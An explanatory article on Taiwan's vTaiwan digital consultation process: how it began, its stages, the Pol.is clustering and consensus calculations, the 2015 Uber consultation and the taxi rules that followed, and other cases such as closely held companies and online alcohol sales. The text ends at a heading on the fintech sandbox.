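# vTaiwan: how Taiwan's online consultation process worked and what it produced

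## How vTaiwan began and how a consultation runs

vTaiwan is a consultation process through which people in Taiwan can help shape rules for the digital economy. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community founded in 2012 that builds open-source tools for public use, opened it in February 2015 at the request of a cabinet minister, Jaclyn Tsai. The "v" stands for virtual. A consultation combines online opinion-gathering with livestreamed meetings between officials and the people a rule would affect, and the responsible ministry replies at the end. By December 2023, vTaiwan (2023) counted more than 28 issues that had gone through the process.

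### From the occupation of parliament to a website

In March and April 2014 protesters, most of them students, occupied Taiwan's legislature for 22 days in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. They objected to the Cross-Strait Service Trade Agreement, a deal with China that the government had negotiated behind closed doors and was trying to rush through parliament. Liz Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, described walking through the site and finding groups of strangers going over the agreement point by point, while technical crews broadcast the street debates to the rest of the country. Polls at the time put confidence in the president barely above single digits. In Barry's account, g0v emerged from the protest with more public credibility than the government.

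The government's consultation programme began before the website. Tsai, a former general counsel of IBM in Greater China, was a minister without portfolio, which in Taiwan is a cabinet member who coordinates work across several ministries but heads none. According to g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), the volunteers' inventory of issues, she opened a "Virtual World Law Adjustment Program" in June 2014, and in July she invited every ministry to propose at least one internet-related case for public consultation. Finding people to consult was harder. *From g0v to gov* (2015), a set of slides by Audrey Tang (唐鳳), one of vTaiwan's main builders, quotes a complaint from a 9 December meeting on telework: "We can't find teleworker representatives."

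On 20 December Tsai went to a g0v hackathon, a gathering where volunteers build software together, and asked whether they could "create a platform for rational discussion and deliberation of policy issues" for the whole nation. The site was up within weeks, with closely held companies and equity crowdfunding as its opening topics. (Some accounts, vTaiwan's own among them, give 2014 as the launch year, presumably counting from the request.)

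In a broadcast interview that Barry reproduces, Tsai said that g0v's volunteers would set and maintain all the rules of discussion, while she would make sure that ministries answered any question within seven days. *CrowdLaw for Congress* (2021), a set of case studies from the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, lists three parties to the work. Ministries sponsor issues and submit drafts. Staff at the Science and Technology Law Institute, a government-sponsored body, rewrite that material so that laypeople can discuss it. A g0v task force runs the website.

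Government officials did most of the drafting. g0v recorded that ministries usually supplied a draft when they proposed an issue, and sometimes commissioned it from a professor or from the Institute, which also briefed participants on foreign law. Participants joined working groups that went through drafts on camera, starting in March 2015. But in every case up to 2017 that reached parliament, the government wrote the final version. No vTaiwan rule required this; it happened because nobody outside government had yet drafted a whole bill.

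### The four stages

The standard description of vTaiwan has four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Tang has since suggested labelling the diagram of these stages "the vTaiwan process, circa 2016", because practice has moved on. Even then, no written rule fixed when an issue should advance. The community decided case by case, by rough consensus, a term from internet engineering for a position that participants can live with, declared without a formal majority vote. Tang said in a transcript on archive.tw that nobody is completely happy with a rough consensus, but people accept that it is better overall. According to the GovLab, some issues took as little as three months and others more than a year.

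Anyone may propose an issue at weekly Wednesday meetings, which people attend in person or online. The process starts only if the ministry with legal responsibility for the subject agrees to answer for the issue and a volunteer facilitator agrees to see it through every later stage. Participants use Hackpad for shared notes and SlideShare for documents. The proposal stage has no set length, and it ends with an adopted issue, a ministry and facilitator assigned to it, and a first list of stakeholders. Tang's 2015 slides add that the main stakeholders had to be internet users, the issue had to bear directly on a law or regulation, and no solution could be fixed in advance.

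An issue can fail at this stage if a ministry refuses to take it up. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* counts such refusals among vTaiwan's main weaknesses. As a result, vTaiwan's success rates cover only issues that a ministry had already agreed to take up.

The opinion stage is the longest, because each round lasts at least a month and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Volunteers publish the background documents along with a glossary that anyone can edit. They then send "rolling questionnaires" to known stakeholders, who describe their experience of the issue and name other people to ask, who then get the same form. Facebook advertisements spread the questionnaire more widely. Respondents can stay anonymous and can offer to give a longer interview. Participants question ministries on a forum called Discourse and vote on statements in Pol.is, the survey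 software described below. When a round closes, the volunteers write one report with the raw numbers and another interpreting them, publish both, and send them to the ministry. The ministry and the volunteers then decide together whether to hold another round or move to the next stage.

The main risk at this stage is an unrepresentative group, because participants select themselves. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, puts turnout in the Pol.is surveys at between 350 and 2,300 people and suggests that those with less money or education are likely to be missing. About 85 per cent of the population was online, so interest, spare time and knowing people already involved probably affected turnout more than internet access did. A questionnaire that spreads by referral does little to correct for these factors. Large totals also need care, because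 the GovLab reports that 200,000 people have participated in vTaiwan, whereas Participedia gives the same figure as the size of a mailing list, many of whose members never comment.

vTaiwan was built to collect every relevant argument, and self-selection among participants is a smaller problem for that purpose than for measuring what the Taiwanese public thinks.

In the reflection stage, participants meet in person. The ministry and the volunteers choose a facilitator, agree on the scope, hold a preparatory meeting at least a week ahead, and draw the agenda from the opinion reports. They invite scholars, officials, companies and the most active online participants. Everyone else can watch the livestream and comment in a chat window, and the facilitator brings some of those comments into the discussion. The facilitator follows the Focused Conversation Method, which starts with facts and moves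 through feelings and interpretations to decisions. According to Tsai, a stenographic transcript went online two to three hours later. She also said the meeting was needed only when no consensus had formed online, but it became a standard step in the later four-stage scheme.

This stage depends on the right people coming. Tang has said that the legitimacy of the whole process rested on all domestic stakeholders showing up and agreeing, and that this arrangement did not work for Uber. The people who attend are also not simply a sample of those who voted. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) studied a later vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation where some attendees had not taken part in the online survey. The GovLab notes that the consultation on a regulatory sandbox for financial technology (a legal exemption that lets firms test new services for a limited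 time) skipped this reflection stage because there was pressure to legislate at once.

At the legislation stage, the ministry and the volunteers review the reports, the transcript and the rough consensus, and the ministry then decides what to do. It can settle the issue itself with a guideline, a policy or a statement, often with a point-by-point explanation of why it will not legislate, or it can draft a bill and send it to parliament. The stage has no deadline. A ministry may reject points that participants agreed on. A bill may also stall in parliament, and Tsai could not promise anything on legislators' behalf.

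### How far the promise bound the government

vTaiwan's results were less binding on the government than Barry claimed. Barry wrote that Tsai offered "binding consultation", with government decisions bound by the popular will expressed on the platform. But in Barry's own outline of the last stage, the government can either act on the consensus points or explain one by one why they are not yet feasible. In the interview, Tsai spoke of replies within seven days and of open records, and did not mention being bound by results. The clearest evidence is an early notice to participants, in which vTaiwan described their opinions as "a reference for supervisory authorities when drafting policies".

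No statute backed the promise either. The volunteers tried to get one through a clause in the Digital Communications Act, a bill that itself came out of vTaiwan. The clause would have given the cabinet a legal framework for responding to cross-ministry issues raised on such forums, but parliament did not pass the bill in 2019. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018) quotes Beth Noveck, the GovLab's director, who said that most participatory projects have this problem and struggle to earn citizens' trust as a result, although she considered Taiwan's "far more institutionalized" than others.

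So the duty was political. A ministry that took up an issue had promised to answer in public and on the record, with a transcript anyone could check. That promise can put pressure on a minister who cares about it, but participants have no remedy if the minister stops caring.

### From a forum to Pol.is

The first version of vTaiwan gathered opinions on Discourse, web forum software that lets people write posts and reply to others. Each ministry had its own account, which moderators could tag to start the seven-day clock. Three volunteers worked full time to keep this going, but Barry reports that the number of people consulted averaged in the tens. That is consistent with Tang's June 2015 figures of 250 participants and 45 working-group members, when the site listed about ten topics.

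The replacement was Pol.is, an American program that displays camps of opinion and the points they share. Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, had persuaded open-source conference organisers to try it during a dispute, and it broke the deadlock. vTaiwan first used it in July 2015, for the consultation on Uber.

Barry credits the change with a hundredfold rise in participation, but her own average of about 1,000 people per issue for the later surveys suggests that this is too high. The earlier and later counts also measure different activities, since clicking "agree" takes far less effort than writing a post, and the organisers had begun to advertise the surveys on Facebook. The saving in labour is easier to attribute to the software, because participants could not reply to one another and moderators had no arguments to referee, although someone still had to screen new statements. Discourse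 remained in use, and the GovLab still lists it, alongside Pol.is, as the place for questions to ministries.

### How Pol.is calculates

A Pol.is survey opens with a handful of statements from the organisers. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Under the instructions for vTaiwan's first survey, *UberX 自用車載客*, participants were to begin with "I feel", put separate feelings in separate statements, and not write questions. The developers say they left out reply threads because threads give one person more power to drag the conversation off topic (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

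Organisers have a good deal of influence over a consultation through the statements they write and the ones they let in. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Pol.is conversations from around the world and found that the median organiser wrote 23 opening statements. Under the strict setting, a new statement stays hidden until a moderator approves it, and its author never learns the decision.

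Pol.is puts the votes into a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people do not vote on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. The analysis does not use the text of the statements, so Pol.is worked in Chinese from the start.

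A table with 100 statements places each participant at a point in a space of 100 dimensions. To make the points viewable, the software reduces the dimensions to two with principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1901. The method finds the direction in which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference. If people who agree with statement 3 tend to disagree with statement 17, both statements contribute to the same axis. On the resulting map, people who voted alike are close together. Because the averages filled in for missing votes move infrequent voters towards the centre, the software multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements voted on). Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 moves to twice the original distance.

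Next the software divides the map into opinion groups using k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates the groups best, judged by how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group. The display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row.

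The search for groups starts at two, so a public with no real division would still appear as two camps. The number of groups is also somewhat unstable. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes of 112 conversations, the number matched the reported one in only 70. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public*, object more generally that the method forces people into separate groups and ignores the content of their statements.

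The last step is to look for statements that every group accepts. The current software ranks them by what The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. For each group, take the number who agreed plus 1 and divide it by the number who voted plus 2. Then multiply the results for all the groups:

score = (agrees₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agrees₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

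Small and colleagues give the same formula. With the added 1 and 2, a group with no votes scores one half, and a few early votes can't push the score to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score.

In a hypothetical survey, a group of 80 people and a group of 40 all vote on two statements. Each statement gets 84 agree votes out of 120, or 70 per cent, so an ordinary poll would show them as equally popular.

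| | Group of 80 | Group of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 78 agree: 79/82 = 0.963 | 6 agree: 7/42 = 0.167 | 0.16 |
| Statement B | 56 agree: 57/82 = 0.695 | 28 agree: 29/42 = 0.690 | 0.48 |

Statement A is the larger group's opinion. Statement B has moderate support in both groups and scores three times as high. The smaller group counts as much as the larger one, and even a group of five people could lower a statement's score almost as much. But the formula protects only groups that took part and that the software identified. The Computational Democracy Project itself points out that drawing the groups differently would change the scores. Scores from different surveys aren't directly comparable either, because they depend on the number of groups. If 70 per cent of every group agrees, the score is about 0.49 with two groups and about 0.17 with five.

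There is no good evidence that the 2015 version used this score. Small and colleagues described it in 2021 but did not say when it was introduced. They do say that another feature, which gives some statements priority in the order of voting, did not yet exist at the time of the 2015 Uber survey, and Gelauff dates it to January 2018. That feature favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement gets 121 times the weight of one with unanimous disagreement, other things being equal.

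They did have a button marked "common opinions", which showed points that people in different camps shared. Tang later recalled a threshold rather than a product, with ideas that had more than 85 per cent approval across the groups becoming the agenda for ministers. If that meant 85 per cent within each group, neither of the invented statements would have reached the meeting.

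## The Uber consultation, from the 2015 vote to the taxi rules

Uber had operated in Taiwan since 2013, and by 2015 it was offering UberX, which let people drive paying passengers in their own cars. Tang later recalled that the drivers had no professional licences and that people argued over whether this was a "sharing economy" when nobody was really carpooling. It was also unclear who insured the passengers and how much tax Uber paid. Uber called itself a technology platform and had not registered as a transport business, so the transport ministry regarded its cars as unlicensed taxis.

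vTaiwan's existing procedure, which relied on every domestic stakeholder taking part, did not suit this dispute, as Tang acknowledged. Uber was a foreign company that was already carrying passengers, and it could carry on whether or not it joined a working group. The organisers therefore opened with a Pol.is survey in which anyone could vote, and brought the parties together only afterwards. Jaclyn Tsai called the new arrangement "vTaiwan 2.0".

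### The vote of July and August 2015

The prompt in *UberX 自用車載客* asked whether UberX, which offered different choices and experiences, needed to follow the same laws as yellow taxis and car-rental firms. A note told participants that the survey was meant to find distinct groups and the opinions they shared, not to take a headcount.

A moderator had posted ten opening statements on 30 June. Three were about identity, such as "I am a Taxi driver". The others covered peak-time pricing, drivers working for several companies, the ministry's duty to crack down on unlicensed taxis, car markings, insurance, tax, and reporting disputes to the ministry. By the end of 15 July, which Moats and Tseng treat as the first official day, the survey had 22 statements, 19 of them from the moderator's account.

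Voting ran until mid-August. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 comments, or about 27 votes each. Small and colleagues give similar figures, close to 2,000 people and nearly 200 comments, but they analyze only 1,238 participants and 98 comments, because moderators had removed the other half of the comments and the software had left out people who voted only a few times.

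Pol.is divided the participants into four opinion groups on 15 July, three on 16 July and two on 17 July. The early groups mean little, since Moats and Tseng's graph for the first day shows only about thirty people. The final two groups, one broadly against Uber and the other broadly in favour, lasted until the end. Tang's (2015) slides in *à le gouvernement* put them at 45 and 54 per cent, and later at 43 and 56.

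Several statements had support in both groups. Uber's own analysis of the *UberX 自用車載客* survey gives the number of voters behind each rate:

| Statement, in summary | Voters | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The government should use Uber's challenge to improve the supervision and rating of taxis, so that taxi users and drivers get the same quality of service | 233 | 95% |
| Drivers should go through vetting, and safety comes first | 471 | 94% |
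| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 555 | 92% |

Accounts of vTaiwan often repeat the 95 per cent figure, which amounts to about 220 people. Participants shared a standard but disagreed about whether UberX already met it. Among people who had used Uber, 81 per cent thought its existing protections for passengers were sufficient, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not.

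### How the moderators and the software shaped the result

Moats and Tseng wanted to see how the two camps had formed. A data scientist at Pol.is gave them the daily votes and recalculated the groups for each of 30 days. They used these data to draw networks with one kind of point for participants and another for comments, and lines linking participants to the comments they had agreed with. The layout program pulls connected points together, so clusters can overlap. They then coloured each participant by Pol.is group and read the comments behind the patterns.

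The groups' views overlapped. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the low prices and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance and local regulation. Moats and Tseng think the "anti-Uber" group was really against legalising Uber in its existing form.

They blame the division partly on the prompt, which invited a yes or a no, and partly on a display that showed people as members of one camp or the other. In their data, the split came slightly before the comments turned into a contest between praise and criticism of Uber. That order fits the idea that the display hardened the divide, but they concede that the votes may have been polarising anyway. They also acknowledge that their graphs leave out negative votes, because a network has no line for a disagreement. Pol.is counts those votes, and they may account for most of the polarisation it found.

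Small and colleagues, who include the developers of Pol.is, considered the same vote a success. The main axis of their map, support for or opposition to Uber, accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in votes. The next axis, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2 per cent, because most people on both sides favoured regulation. They also found that wording mattered a great deal. The anti-Uber group rejected a claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. A poll with fixed questions might not have revealed this difference. Small and colleagues also advise organisers against binary questions, although the Uber prompt was one.

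The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A 92 per cent vote for insurance remains valid however the software groups the voters. Moats and Tseng's criticism is a stronger objection to the popular story that Pol.is discovered two hostile camps and reconciled them.

The moderators' part in the survey was larger than most accounts suggest. They deleted nearly half of the 145 comments listed in Moats and Tseng's appendix. Most of the remaining comments came from the moderator's account, and more than a dozen of these were shorter or clearer versions of comments that had just been deleted. Some deletions were routine, such as those of a sentence praising Uber that appeared four times in about five minutes. Others changed the argument. On 16 July several participants attacked the government for tolerating an illegal business. The moderator deleted their comments, possibly for length, and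 seems to have replaced them with a statement that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens need not express an opinion. None of the deleted comments had made that last point. The replacement received more negative votes than any other comment in the survey.

This also complicates Tang's account of the vote, in which each group's leading statement softened after a week as people looked for wider support. Tang says the anti-Uber group moved from calling for Uber's company registration to be cancelled to saying that the ministry had a duty to act against all unlicensed drivers. The pro-Uber group, in the same account, came to praise Uber for freeing drivers from dependence on a single fleet, and gained two percentage points. But the milder anti-Uber statement closely matches one of the moderator's ten opening statements, which is two weeks older than the harsh one. The pro-Uber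 statement resembles one that the moderator's account posted on 22 July. Participants may well have shifted their support towards milder statements, but there is little sign that they wrote them. New people were also still joining, so a two-point gain doesn't show that anyone switched sides.

Gelauff's study of 119 Pol.is conversations suggests that such intervention is common. In 61 per cent of them, the organiser added statements after voting had begun, with a median of nine (the Uber moderator added at least 27). These late additions were about forty times as likely to be near-copies of comments written before them as of comments written after them, as would be expected if organisers were rewording earlier comments. The study had no controlled comparison, so it cannot establish how far organisers changed the votes. Participants fell into two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations with a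 reported number of groups, which makes the two Uber camps look less peculiar to Taiwan's taxi dispute.

### The meeting of 27 August

The parties met in person on 27 August 2015, with nearly 200 people watching online by the end. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), the facilitator presented six joint suggestions from the survey and said that some contradicted one another. The transport ministry, Uber and the large fleet Taiwan Taxi then had about 15 minutes each.

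The ministry's representative, Wang Mu-heng, argued that Uber was running a transport business because it set the prices, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. Taxi drivers were already among the country's low earners, at a little over NT$20,000 a month, and the cities had too many of them. He offered Uber a place inside the licensed taxi trade and said the government was already working on a category of higher-grade taxis.

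Uber's managers quoted the survey statements that favoured them and asked for new regulations. They advertised NT$20 million of extra cover for passengers and third parties, but could not name the insurer when a critic asked. Uber's lawyer promised to send the policy to Tsai's office after the meeting. The lawyer also accepted the facilitator's summary that getting drivers professionally licensed was not the main obstacle. The vehicle rules were harder to meet, because a rental company needed NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars.

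The taxi side was more open to change than its public position suggested. Taiwan Taxi said that all its cars would take card payments by October, and that it could match Uber if the government let better taxis charge more. Wang Ming-hsiung, who chaired the Taipei taxi trade association, offered to supply Uber with licensed vehicles. Finance ministry officials attended but, according to the transcript, made no commitments on tax.

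One speaker objected to Uber's use of the vote, saying that the law decides whether Uber's drivers are employees, even if most participants might think they are not. Tsai closed by asking Uber to disclose its Taiwanese income and to say plainly whether its local company would take responsibility for claims. The facilitator promised at least 30 more days of online discussion.

Tang later said that the parties were bound by what they had said in the live consultation, "and they agreed". The transcript shows only that individual companies made a few specific promises in public, and nobody asked the participants to agree to the six suggestions. In another interview, Tang described the consensus as covering tax, displayed registration and insurance, and added that UberX "did not yet meet these promises".

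### New taxis and higher fines, 2016–2017

According to the online magazine Shareable, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus on 23 May 2016, though Tang dates the ratification to August. The ratified points, as Tang lists them, differed from the six suggestions. Cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. The government should also support cooperative platforms in areas with few taxis. The point about colour probably came from the later discussions, since none of the six suggestions mentioned it and moderators had deleted the one listed comment arguing that Uber cars need not be yellow.

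In late October 2016 the ministry published rules for the multi-purpose taxi, a new licence class for taxis booked by app. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that operators would have to show customers the car's model and plate number, the driver's registration number, reviews from other customers and an estimated price. Fares could not be lower than those of ordinary taxis, and local governments would set the maximum. Any company, including Uber, could apply, but the rules did not legalise paid rides in private cars.

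The government raised the penalties for unlicensed passenger transport at almost the same time. The cabinet announced in October that policymakers had agreed to the increase, and on 16 December parliament amended the Highway Act to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about US$780,000. Uber complained in Fortune (2016) of "a rushed decision, taken without consultation". *Government holds firm in talks with Uber* (Wu, Chen and Kuo, 2017) reported that the transport minister, Ho Chen Tan, told the company in January 2017 that it must pay local taxes, carry insurance and accept supervision. His ministry still refused to allow private cars.

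Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017. According to *Uber extends olive branch to motc, taxis*, a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, the company faced fines of up to NT$45.1 million and offered in a letter to work with taxi companies. Uber returned to Taipei on 13 April, but in partnership with licensed rental-car companies (Fortune, 2017).

### The rental-car rule of 2019

The taxi trade saw the rental partnership as a way around the law. The Taipei Times (2019) reported in January that some drivers were threatening to protest before the Lunar New Year. In February the ministry proposed an amendment to Article 103-1 of its transport regulations. Rental cars with drivers would have to charge by the hour or the day and return to the garage after each trip, which would have ended Uber's service as it then operated. About 5,000 Uber drivers demonstrated in Taipei on 21 April.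 A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) called the rule a crude measure whose unstated purpose was to protect the taxi fleets.

In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had shut it out of the consultation, along with drivers, rental firms and customers. This is only partly convincing, because Uber described a 60-day comment period in another statement. On 10 April, while that period was still open, Uber executive Amit Jain raised the rule with Tang, by then a minister, according to a transcript on archive.tw (2019). But a comment period offered much less than the 2015 process, in which the parties questioned one another on camera. Nothing in the accounts of the 2019 rule suggests that the ministry took it to vTaiwan.

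The rule took effect on 6 June 2019, with fines of NT$9,000 to NT$90,000 from October, according to Taiwan News. Uber gave in and agreed to serve multi-purpose taxis. In late November, only 2,000 to 3,000 of about 12,000 Uber drivers had taxi plates, although 7,000 to 8,000 had a taxi driver's certificate, according to figures in the Taipei Times (2019). By then the ministry had let multi-purpose taxis quote fares in advance through an app. Tang now describes Uber as a registered taxi fleet, Q-Taxi, that does not undercut metered fares, though in 2019 Uber preferred to call itself a technology platform for such fleets.

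### Which agreed points became rules

The table takes the three statements above, the rest of the six suggestions and the two points that Tang lists as ratified.

| Agreed point | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Passenger insurance | No new rule. Taxis already had to carry it, and the duty reached Uber's drivers as they became taxi drivers. |
| Vetting of drivers | No new rule. The 2019 amendment pushed Uber's drivers into the existing taxi examination. |
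| Better supervision and rating of taxis | Adopted in part in 2016: multi-purpose taxis must show customer reviews. |
| Registration and driver details on display | Adopted in 2016, through the app. |
| A convincing answer on tax | Not in the taxi rules. The tax authorities pursued Uber separately. |
| Fair rules that protect no vested interest | Disputed, given the minimum fare of 2016 and the rental-car rule of 2019. |
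| Stricter checks than for other platforms | Existing taxi licensing continued. |
| Registered private cars, limited to two trips a day | Rejected. |
| Drivers free to join several fleets | No rule reported. |
| App-booked cars need not be yellow | Adopted in 2016, for licensed taxis only. |
| Cooperatives in areas with few taxis | Allowed under the multi-purpose rules, according to Tang. |

Fortune (2016) reported in August that the authorities were demanding back taxes from Uber while overhauling the tax rules for all foreign online services. The new rules would probably have applied to Uber even without a consultation.

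### How much the consultation can claim

The multi-purpose taxi is the best evidence that vTaiwan influenced policy. The rules of October 2016 required much of what participants had asked for, including visible driver details and customer ratings, and they opened app-based service to every company. But the ministry was already planning higher-grade taxis before the meeting, where Taiwan Taxi asked for permission to charge more for better service. The consultation probably influenced the contents of the new licence and made it easier to defend in public, but it is much harder to argue that the licence would not have existed without it.

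Uber went on using private cars for almost a year and a half after the August meeting, and stopped within two months of the vote to raise the fines. It moved from rental cars to taxis only when the 2019 rule left it little choice. *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, reports that a court ruled in November 2015 that the ministry could not ban Uber outright, which left the ministry to rely on fines and new legislation. Taxi drivers kept up their pressure throughout.

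## What became of the other consultations

vTaiwan's first two topics, closely held companies and equity crowdfunding, went online in February 2015, five months before the Uber survey. Both led to new rules within the year, without Pol.is and with far fewer people. Later consultations drew more participants but had less to show for it in law.

### Closely held companies

At the hackathon where she asked for the platform, Jaclyn Tsai also asked whether Taiwanese start-ups could stop registering in the Cayman Islands, according to Tang's slides. Founders registered abroad because Taiwan's company law made it hard to raise money from investors without losing control of the firm. The vTaiwan consultation was about whether the law should offer a more flexible type of company with few shareholders.

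The discussion opened on the Discourse forum on 1 February 2015. Tang's slides list "132 total" for this first round, which could mean people or posts. Barry's *vTaiwan* reports about 200 suggestions, 2,000 livestream viewers and 20 people who contributed face to face, so a small group did the detailed work.

Barry also says, wrongly, that parliament signed the result into law on 1 May 2015. The draft went to parliament that day, according to Tang's slides, and a cross-party committee approved it on 1 June. The bill passed its third reading on 15 June, according to the law firm TIPLO's *Amendment to Taiwan Company Act Establishes New Section* (2015). The Presidential Office's official promulgation, *公司法增訂第十三節節名及第三百五十六條之一至第三百五十六條之十四條文；並修正第四百四十九條條文* (2015), gives the same date for the amendment and is itself dated 1 July. The new section took effect on 4 September, according to 林's *Developments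 in the Law in 2015*. vTaiwan's own timeline correctly puts the vote in June.

It is harder to establish how much of the law came from participants. g0v's *vTaiwan* inventory credits the draft text to the Science and Technology Law Institute, working with the law professor Ching-Ping Shao. Shao presented the draft's structure at the public meeting of 12 March. The minutes, vTaiwan's *虛擬世界發展法規調適線上諮詢會議* (2015), record the comments on it, several of which can be checked against the final law.

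A lawyer at the meeting found the draft's definition too loose, because it only allowed a company's articles to restrict the transfer of shares. The law requires such a restriction and allows no more than 50 shareholders. He also asked whether shares with and without a face value could exist side by side, and the law makes each company choose one kind. He proposed that young companies be able to decide matters in writing, without holding meetings. The law lets shareholders vote in writing if they all agree to it, but the new section has no equivalent for boards of directors.

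Shares carrying several votes each are weaker evidence of the consultation's influence. Participants wanted them, and an economics ministry official replied that the ministry could not allow them by reinterpreting the existing Company Act. The new section permits them, but the draft seems to have contained something similar already, since the lawyer asked what would happen to "super-preferred shares" when a company changed its form.

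A law professor from National Taipei University also objected to the whole project at the meeting. He pointed out that Taiwan had more than 470,000 limited companies, a simpler type, compared with about 150,000 companies limited by shares, and asked why the government did not just improve the rules for the simpler type. A venture investor answered that fast-growing firms had different needs, and the representative of FlyingV, a crowdfunding site, said investors would not put money into limited companies.

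The same professor criticized a clause that let a company do without a supervisor, the officer who checks the directors on behalf of shareholders. He said it would make the players their own referee. The cabinet's bill omitted the clause. The comparison table in the Legislative Yuan's *「公司法」部分條文修正草案條文條文對照表* (2015) shows that the parliamentary committee then added a similar one and also allowed a company to do without a board. Neither provision appears in the promulgated law. The cabinet's explanatory notes cite Singapore and Hong Kong for the limit of 50 shareholders and American business practice for the special classes of shares.

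Specialists wrote a draft, a public meeting exposed gaps in it, and the government closed some of them in its later text. That is a good result for a consultation, though the *vTaiwan* page of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, overstates it by calling it "a crowdsourced bill". Apart from Uber, this is the best documented of vTaiwan's cases.

### Equity crowdfunding

The other opening topic was whether small companies could sell shares to the public through websites. The Financial Supervisory Commission, Taiwan's financial regulator, approved a regulation in April 2015, about two months after the discussion began. g0v's inventory cites this case as its example of participants supplying part of a rule, because the regulator took the fundraising threshold from their suggestions.

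There is little evidence for that claim. Both the date and the account of the threshold come from the volunteers' inventory, which doesn't give the amount or the number of participants. The Company Act confirms part of the legal background. Under its new Article 356-4, a closely held company may not offer shares to the public except through an equity crowdfunding platform run by a securities firm with the regulator's permission. The limit of 50 shareholders still applies, so few people can invest in each company this way.

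### Online alcohol sales

Taiwan's law forbids selling alcohol through channels that cannot verify the buyer's age, including online shops. According to Horton, the finance ministry had decided around 2011 to legalise online sales, but its talks with alcohol merchants, shopping platforms and groups concerned about children had made no progress. The ministry's question went to vTaiwan in early March 2016.

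About 450 people took part through Pol.is. They agreed that only a handful of platforms and distributors should be allowed to sell, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Pol.is, told Horton that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" once each side could see the other's ideas.

The way the question was framed made agreement easier. *Online conference Part 10 titled “Online Alcohol” is scheduled for March 31st* (2016) said the meeting would focus on opening up online sales on a trial basis, and included the question of how to keep alcohol away from minors. Participants were discussing the conditions for online sales more than whether to allow them. This is hard to reconcile with vTaiwan's own rule against preset solutions. g0v's inventory lists the finance ministry's tax administration as the author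 of the draft, so some of the limits may have come from officials.

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 April, less than two months after the consultation opened. *Taiwan Regulations Loosened for Purchasing Alcohol Online* (Yang, 2016) described its terms, which followed the agreed limits closely. Local authorities would vet sellers and charge them a registration fee. Home delivery remained illegal, and whoever handed over the alcohol had to check the customer's identity card. Violations carried fines of up to NT$250,000, and a seller who lost its registration could not reapply for a year.

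Opponents of online sales remained unconvinced, and two days later a child-welfare group attacked the bill in a Liberty Times article, *反對政府開放網路販酒* (2016). It argued that credit cards were a poor test of age because 15-year-olds could hold supplementary cards, which the payment system could not distinguish from ordinary ones. It trusted convenience stores even less. In a 2013 check by a consumer foundation, 79 per cent of the shops had broken the law on sales to minors. If these claims were right, two of the three agreed limits would have done little to protect children. The high level of agreement among 450 self-selected people did not show whether the safeguards would work.

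The alcohol bill failed because President Tsai Ing-wen's government, which took office on 20 May 2016, withdrew all bills awaiting parliament's approval. Observers told Horton that the new president wanted to set her programme apart from her predecessor's. The bill did not come back. Chia-Liang Kao of g0v warned that ignoring consultation results could make the process look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

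Several accounts still present the case as a success. Barry calls it one because it ended what she says was a six-year deadlock. Nesta lists "the resolution of a disagreement" over alcohol among vTaiwan's achievements and does not mention that no law followed. Horton credits vTaiwan with inspiring regulations on online alcohol sales, but reports a few paragraphs later that the bill was withdrawn.

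The ban remains in place. Article 30 of the Tobacco and Alcohol Administration Act, as published in Taipei City Government's *菸酒管理法* (2017), prohibits selling alcohol by vending machine, mail order or electronic shopping, and sellers who break it face fines of NT$10,000 to NT$50,000 for each violation. Taipei enforces the rule. In *113年度簡上字第17號* (2024), the Taipei High Administrative Court dismissed the appeal of a liquor company that had taken orders by private message through its Facebook page, even though customers could choose to collect and pay in a shop. Legislators have since proposed lifting the ban. Shan reported in *Groups oppose bill to allow sale of alcohol online* that three groups objected because convenience stores were already selling alcohol to minors.

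### Airbnb

The consultation on Airbnb, the short-term rental website, is usually mentioned together with the one on Uber. The Science and Technology Law Institute briefed participants on how other countries regulated both companies. A commentary on PNN, the news site of Taiwan's public broadcaster, called both consultations successes in which the executive had reached a decision after public discussion.

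For Airbnb, however, the commentary does not identify the decision, and g0v's timeline, which records bills and regulations for other topics, has no entry. No change in the rules on short-term letting can be traced to the consultation, though a ministry may have issued guidance that neither account mentions. Without a legal result to support the claim of success, the case can be cited only as a discussion that took place.

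### The fintech sandbox

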